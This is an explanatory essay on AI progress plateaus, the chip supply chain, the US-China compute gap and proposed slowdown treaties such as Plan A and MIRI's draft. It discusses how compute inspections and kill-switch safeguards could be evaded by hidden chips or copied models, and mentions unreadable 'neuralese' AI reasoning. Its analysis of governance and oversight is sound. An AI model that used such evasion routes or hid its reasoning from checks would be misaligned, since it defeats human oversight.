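In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, AI progress slows down and then speeds up again. AI takes over software research and quickly raises software efficiency by a factor of about 1,000, enough for one jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Then the easy software gains run out. Chips and factories improve more slowly, so progress slows until their gains are large enough to replace those from software.

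If algorithms stopped improving while compute per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year and spending 2.5-fold, effective compute would grow 3.75-fold a year instead of about 11-fold. The next jump would take 5.2 years instead of 2.9, or 4.0 years if AI also doubled the pace of chip progress. Progress would slow rather than level off, but mostly because spending kept growing. If investors lost patience and spending also stopped growing, the same jump would take 17 years at today's pace of chip progress.

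If software progress stalled, better chips would help much more if the cause were a lack of compute than if researchers had run out of good ideas. Researchers short of compute could use the new chips to test ideas they already had, and software progress would resume. Without good ideas to test, they would get only the direct gain from faster hardware. The two stalls would look the same from outside. One way to tell them apart would be to give one research team several times its usual compute and see whether its progress recovers.

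The renewed growth would also level off eventually. Today's type of transistor can provide only about two-thirds of another jump. After that, companies would need optical, analogue or other hardware that nobody yet mass-produces, and another lull could follow while they developed it.

### Getting past a plateau needs trade

No country makes an advanced accelerator by itself. The table lists the main places in the supply chain that NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI use.

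| Place | What its companies supply | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerator designs, design software, some high-bandwidth memory | Huawei's designs, for buyers in China |
| Taiwan | Leading-edge manufacture and packaging, mainly by TSMC | Samsung and Intel, at smaller scale |
| Netherlands | ASML's EUV lithography machines | None |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, from SK Hynix and Samsung | Micron, in the United States |
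| Japan | Silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals, machines for coating wafers | Smaller suppliers elsewhere |

These companies already cooperate because they profit from it. OpenAI got Jalapeño made through contracts with Broadcom, which works with TSMC, without a treaty between governments. The same arrangement could keep AI improving after software progress levels off, since faster chip research would give every supplier more to sell. The companies mainly need governments to let them trade and to grant building permits and grid connections at home.

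Governments can withdraw that permission, and American policy has changed direction more than once. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let NVIDIA sell its H200 to China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Parekh's newsletter *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Washington and the American AI companies moved to stop chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad by Chinese firms, and the training of Chinese models on the output of American ones. A formal agreement could make access more predictable. It might also speed up investment, because a company that spends billions on a fab wants to know where it may sell the chips.

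The stronger case for a formal agreement concerns research that no company would pay for. Ord estimates that finding a successor to EUV lithography takes decades, and few investors wait that long. If a better chip technology were possible but unprofitable, as with the ramjet, governments might have to share the cost of developing it. That has not happened in AI so far, and customers have been offering to pay for SK Hynix's production lines in advance.

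### Whether one bloc could go alone

The United States and its partners together have the whole supply chain, so they could keep improving chips without China. Their weakest point is Taiwan, because a blockade or a war there would stop most of the world's production of accelerators, and building enough fabs elsewhere would take years.

China could not do the same this decade. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's research on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei produces in 2026 to have the same total rated performance as 880,000 NVIDIA H100s, and NVIDIA's to match 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4 percent as much compute as NVIDIA, because it makes about a quarter as many chips and each has roughly a seventh of the performance.

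Even that small output relied on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028. By then NVIDIA should have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, or about 100 times as much compute in total.

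Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for those machines until after 2030. AI that could design excellent circuits would help Huawei, but it wouldn't let SMIC print them any smaller.

China has plenty of electricity, but its data centres are short of chips. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) estimated that Huawei has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on satellite images of cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales. Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much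 compute, and would still have eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of the interval. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028.

Chinese companies get a good deal of their compute from abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign clouds at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, more than Huawei's total production this year. It forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If November's US measures succeed, much of this access could disappear.

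China could therefore move past a software plateau only slowly if it relied on its own chips. It could do so much faster by buying foreign hardware or by finding better algorithms, which don't require lithography machines.

### Plan A, a slowdown with inspections

Some people want to pause AI at a certain level so that researchers can make sure more capable systems will do what people intend. The United States and its partners could try this without China. Parekh puts the American lead in models at only three to six months, perhaps growing to nine. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could catch up within a year, though their shortage of chips would limit how fast they advanced after that. The United States could therefore pause briefly, but hardly for several years.

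In July 2026, six forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for delaying advanced AI. They call it Plan A, and AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays the arrival of AI far beyond human ability from 2030 to 2040.

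Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement would control AI chips. The two governments would first take joint control of new supply, which is feasible because few companies design AI chips and few fabs can make them. They would then trace existing accelerators through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. Nearly all chips would go to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors could check what the other is running. The monitoring technology does not exist yet, but *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it would take one or two years to develop.

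This would account for an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips. If a government cheated with the other 1.5 percent, it would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion that way, by the same analysis. The plan can therefore work without trust, at least for a decade. The calculation depends on how much compute a secret project would need, so a big enough advance in algorithms could invalidate it.

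Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause it at about the level of the best human experts. Companies keep these systems inside guarded data centres and use them to work on safety, medicine and other problems. AI research becomes public, which removes much of companies' reason to race for better algorithms.

Plan A also caps growth in robot and compute production at fourfold a year. Compute sales now grow about 2.5-fold a year, so the cap would not slow the current expansion. It is meant for an economy in which AI and robots build factories much faster than people can. In the scenario, the American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and five billion H100-equivalents, over 200 times what NVIDIA will produce in 2026. Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, which fits the plan's forecast of slower growth later in the decade.

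The authors reject a slower schedule because they doubt the deal would last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran held barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous model that needs a huge data centre today might later need only a few racks, which inspectors could easily miss.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does happen. In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. Discussing AI is a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

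### Compute that piles up during a pause

Plan A holds back software while chips keep accumulating. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this could make the eventual explosion much more violent. Total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and almost another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes a software explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks:

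365 / 5² = 14.6 days

In 2040, with about four orders of magnitude more compute than in 2030, the same calculation gives 14 hours (365 / 5⁴ = 0.58 days). Banned algorithms would also accumulate, because companies could study them but not use them. A government that left the agreement could then start using them all at once.

The factor of five is plausible for moderate increases. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, ten times as much compute for experiments makes software progress 2.8 times as fast if nothing else changes, and ten times as fast if AI labour also grows tenfold. Extending the rule across four orders of magnitude is much riskier. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on LessWrong objected that some steps take time however much compute is available. If such steps made up 5 percent of an explosion that would otherwise last a year, it would still take at least 18 days.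 That is alarmingly fast for governments, but long enough for inspectors to notice something.

The danger is greatest if compute limits software progress today, because Plan A's extra chips would then make possible a software explosion that might not happen otherwise. Forethought accepts that the plan has little downside by comparison if an explosion is coming anyway and would almost certainly end in disaster. A breakdown in 2040 would also come after ten more years of safety research, which Forethought's comparison of speeds doesn't include.

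*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as the main safeguard against cheating on an agreement. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also keep running only while they received coded messages from the other country. If either country caught the other cheating, it could then shut down the other's AI.

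Forethought doubts that this threat would work. Inspectors would have to detect cheating within days, and a country that planned to cheat could copy its models elsewhere before the attack. A government might also decide not to carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody fires, but here the victim of cheating would have to attack first and lose its own data centres in return. To prevent the cheater from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy fabs and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

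*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a country that depended less on AI than its rival could use the same switch to win a trade dispute or a war. It also says the plan includes almost nothing about how the two governments would settle their disagreements.

The weakest part of Plan A seems to be its protection against a breakdown, which relies on leaders deciding within days to wreck their own economies. Its controls on chips rely on inspections of large, visible buildings, which governments know how to do.

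### Restricting compute itself

The alternative is to hold back hardware and let software advance slowly. Forethought leans towards starting this way, with a ban on building new data centres and fabs, because governments can lift the ban later if they need more compute. If they allow the build-up first and change their minds, they have to persuade owners to destroy extremely valuable equipment.

Software progress has its own dangers, partly because a better algorithm, unlike a data centre, can leak to a secret project. Extra compute also lets developers run large models that write out their reasoning in words people can check. Without it, they may turn sooner to "neuralese", which is reasoning in strings of numbers that nobody can read. Forethought is unsure whether relying on software progress or on extra compute is safer overall.

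A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion thread proposes a "Plan A*", which keeps many of Plan A's rules but relies on tight limits on chip supply. The commenter thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Some software progress would continue, but more slowly, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. How much more slowly depends on whether clever thinking can replace large experiments.

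Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, have drafted a stricter treaty, which appears on the website If Anyone Builds It. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below the amount used to train GPT-4, and would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The coalition would also ban research that brings AI closer to far exceeding human ability, including the design of better AI chips and advances in making them.

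The training limit shows why the draft includes chips. About 32 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year at their peak speed. Inspectors might already struggle to find 32 hidden chips, and would be even less likely to find three that were ten times as fast.

| Plan | Software | Compute | Research on better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Advances under a shared ceiling | Grows up to fourfold a year, with inspections | Continues |
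| Forethought's alternative | Advances slowly | No new data centres or fabs | No direct limit |
| Plan A* | Continues with less compute for experiments | Tight limits on chip supply | No direct limit |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Ban on research that advances AI | Registered, monitored and limited in use | Banned |

Unrestricted chip research could weaken a limit on compute. If companies had to stop building data centres but could still replace old accelerators with better ones, existing fabs would keep supplying improved chips. If energy efficiency kept improving 1.4-fold a year, as it has recently, a site with a fixed power supply would have almost 30 times as much compute after ten years. Holding compute steady therefore requires limiting either research on better chips or their installation.

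AI Futures Project's "Plan S" is a nearly complete shutdown. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues for Plan A instead, because a full pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more time a secret project would have. MIRI's Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades governments to choose a shutdown. He expects people who work with AI on safety to settle on wrong answers and carry on regardless.

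### The case against any slowdown

Many critics reject all of these plans because they do not expect AI far beyond human ability any time soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. If AI is about to level off by itself, a treaty would impose large burdens to prevent something that wouldn't happen anyway. Supporters of Plan A mostly agree with that reasoning but dispute that AI is about to level off. The speed of progress in 2026 supports their view, although it doesn't settle how far AI will go.

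Other critics think companies can solve the safety problems as they arise. They point out that models have so far turned out to be manageable despite predictions of disaster. Séb Krier argues that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan proposes the opposite. Trial and error works well when mistakes are small enough to correct, and the two sides disagree about whether AI's mistakes will stay that small.

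A slowdown would also lead to deaths if it delayed medical advances. Alexander supports Plan A but acknowledges that trying to prevent technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets. He responds that the plan's scenario still includes cancer cures by 2035 and economic growth far above anything on record. But these benefits are the plan's own optimistic forecast, and they would be smaller under a treaty that also limited compute and chip research.

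Some opponents of chip controls fear that governments tracking every powerful chip might use the same powers to watch or silence people. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would cover data-centre chips such as the $40,000 H100, not phones and laptops. The largest successful training run spread over scattered computers has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading models, so regulators could ignore ordinary computers for now. That argument would weaken as chips and algorithms improve, because dangerous training would need less equipment.

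An agreement could also change who leads. In Plan A, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent. All algorithms also become public. Forethought, which is sympathetic to the plan, warns that China would be much more likely to win a race that began after the deal broke down. American officials who care most about staying ahead would have good reason to refuse such a deal, but China would have less reason to sign one that kept the old shares.

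The case for a treaty is weaker if hardware drives the explosion than if software alone does. Each new generation of chips spends months in a fab, which gives governments time to notice and intervene. They would have much less warning of a software explosion on existing accelerators, and export controls could do little to stop it.
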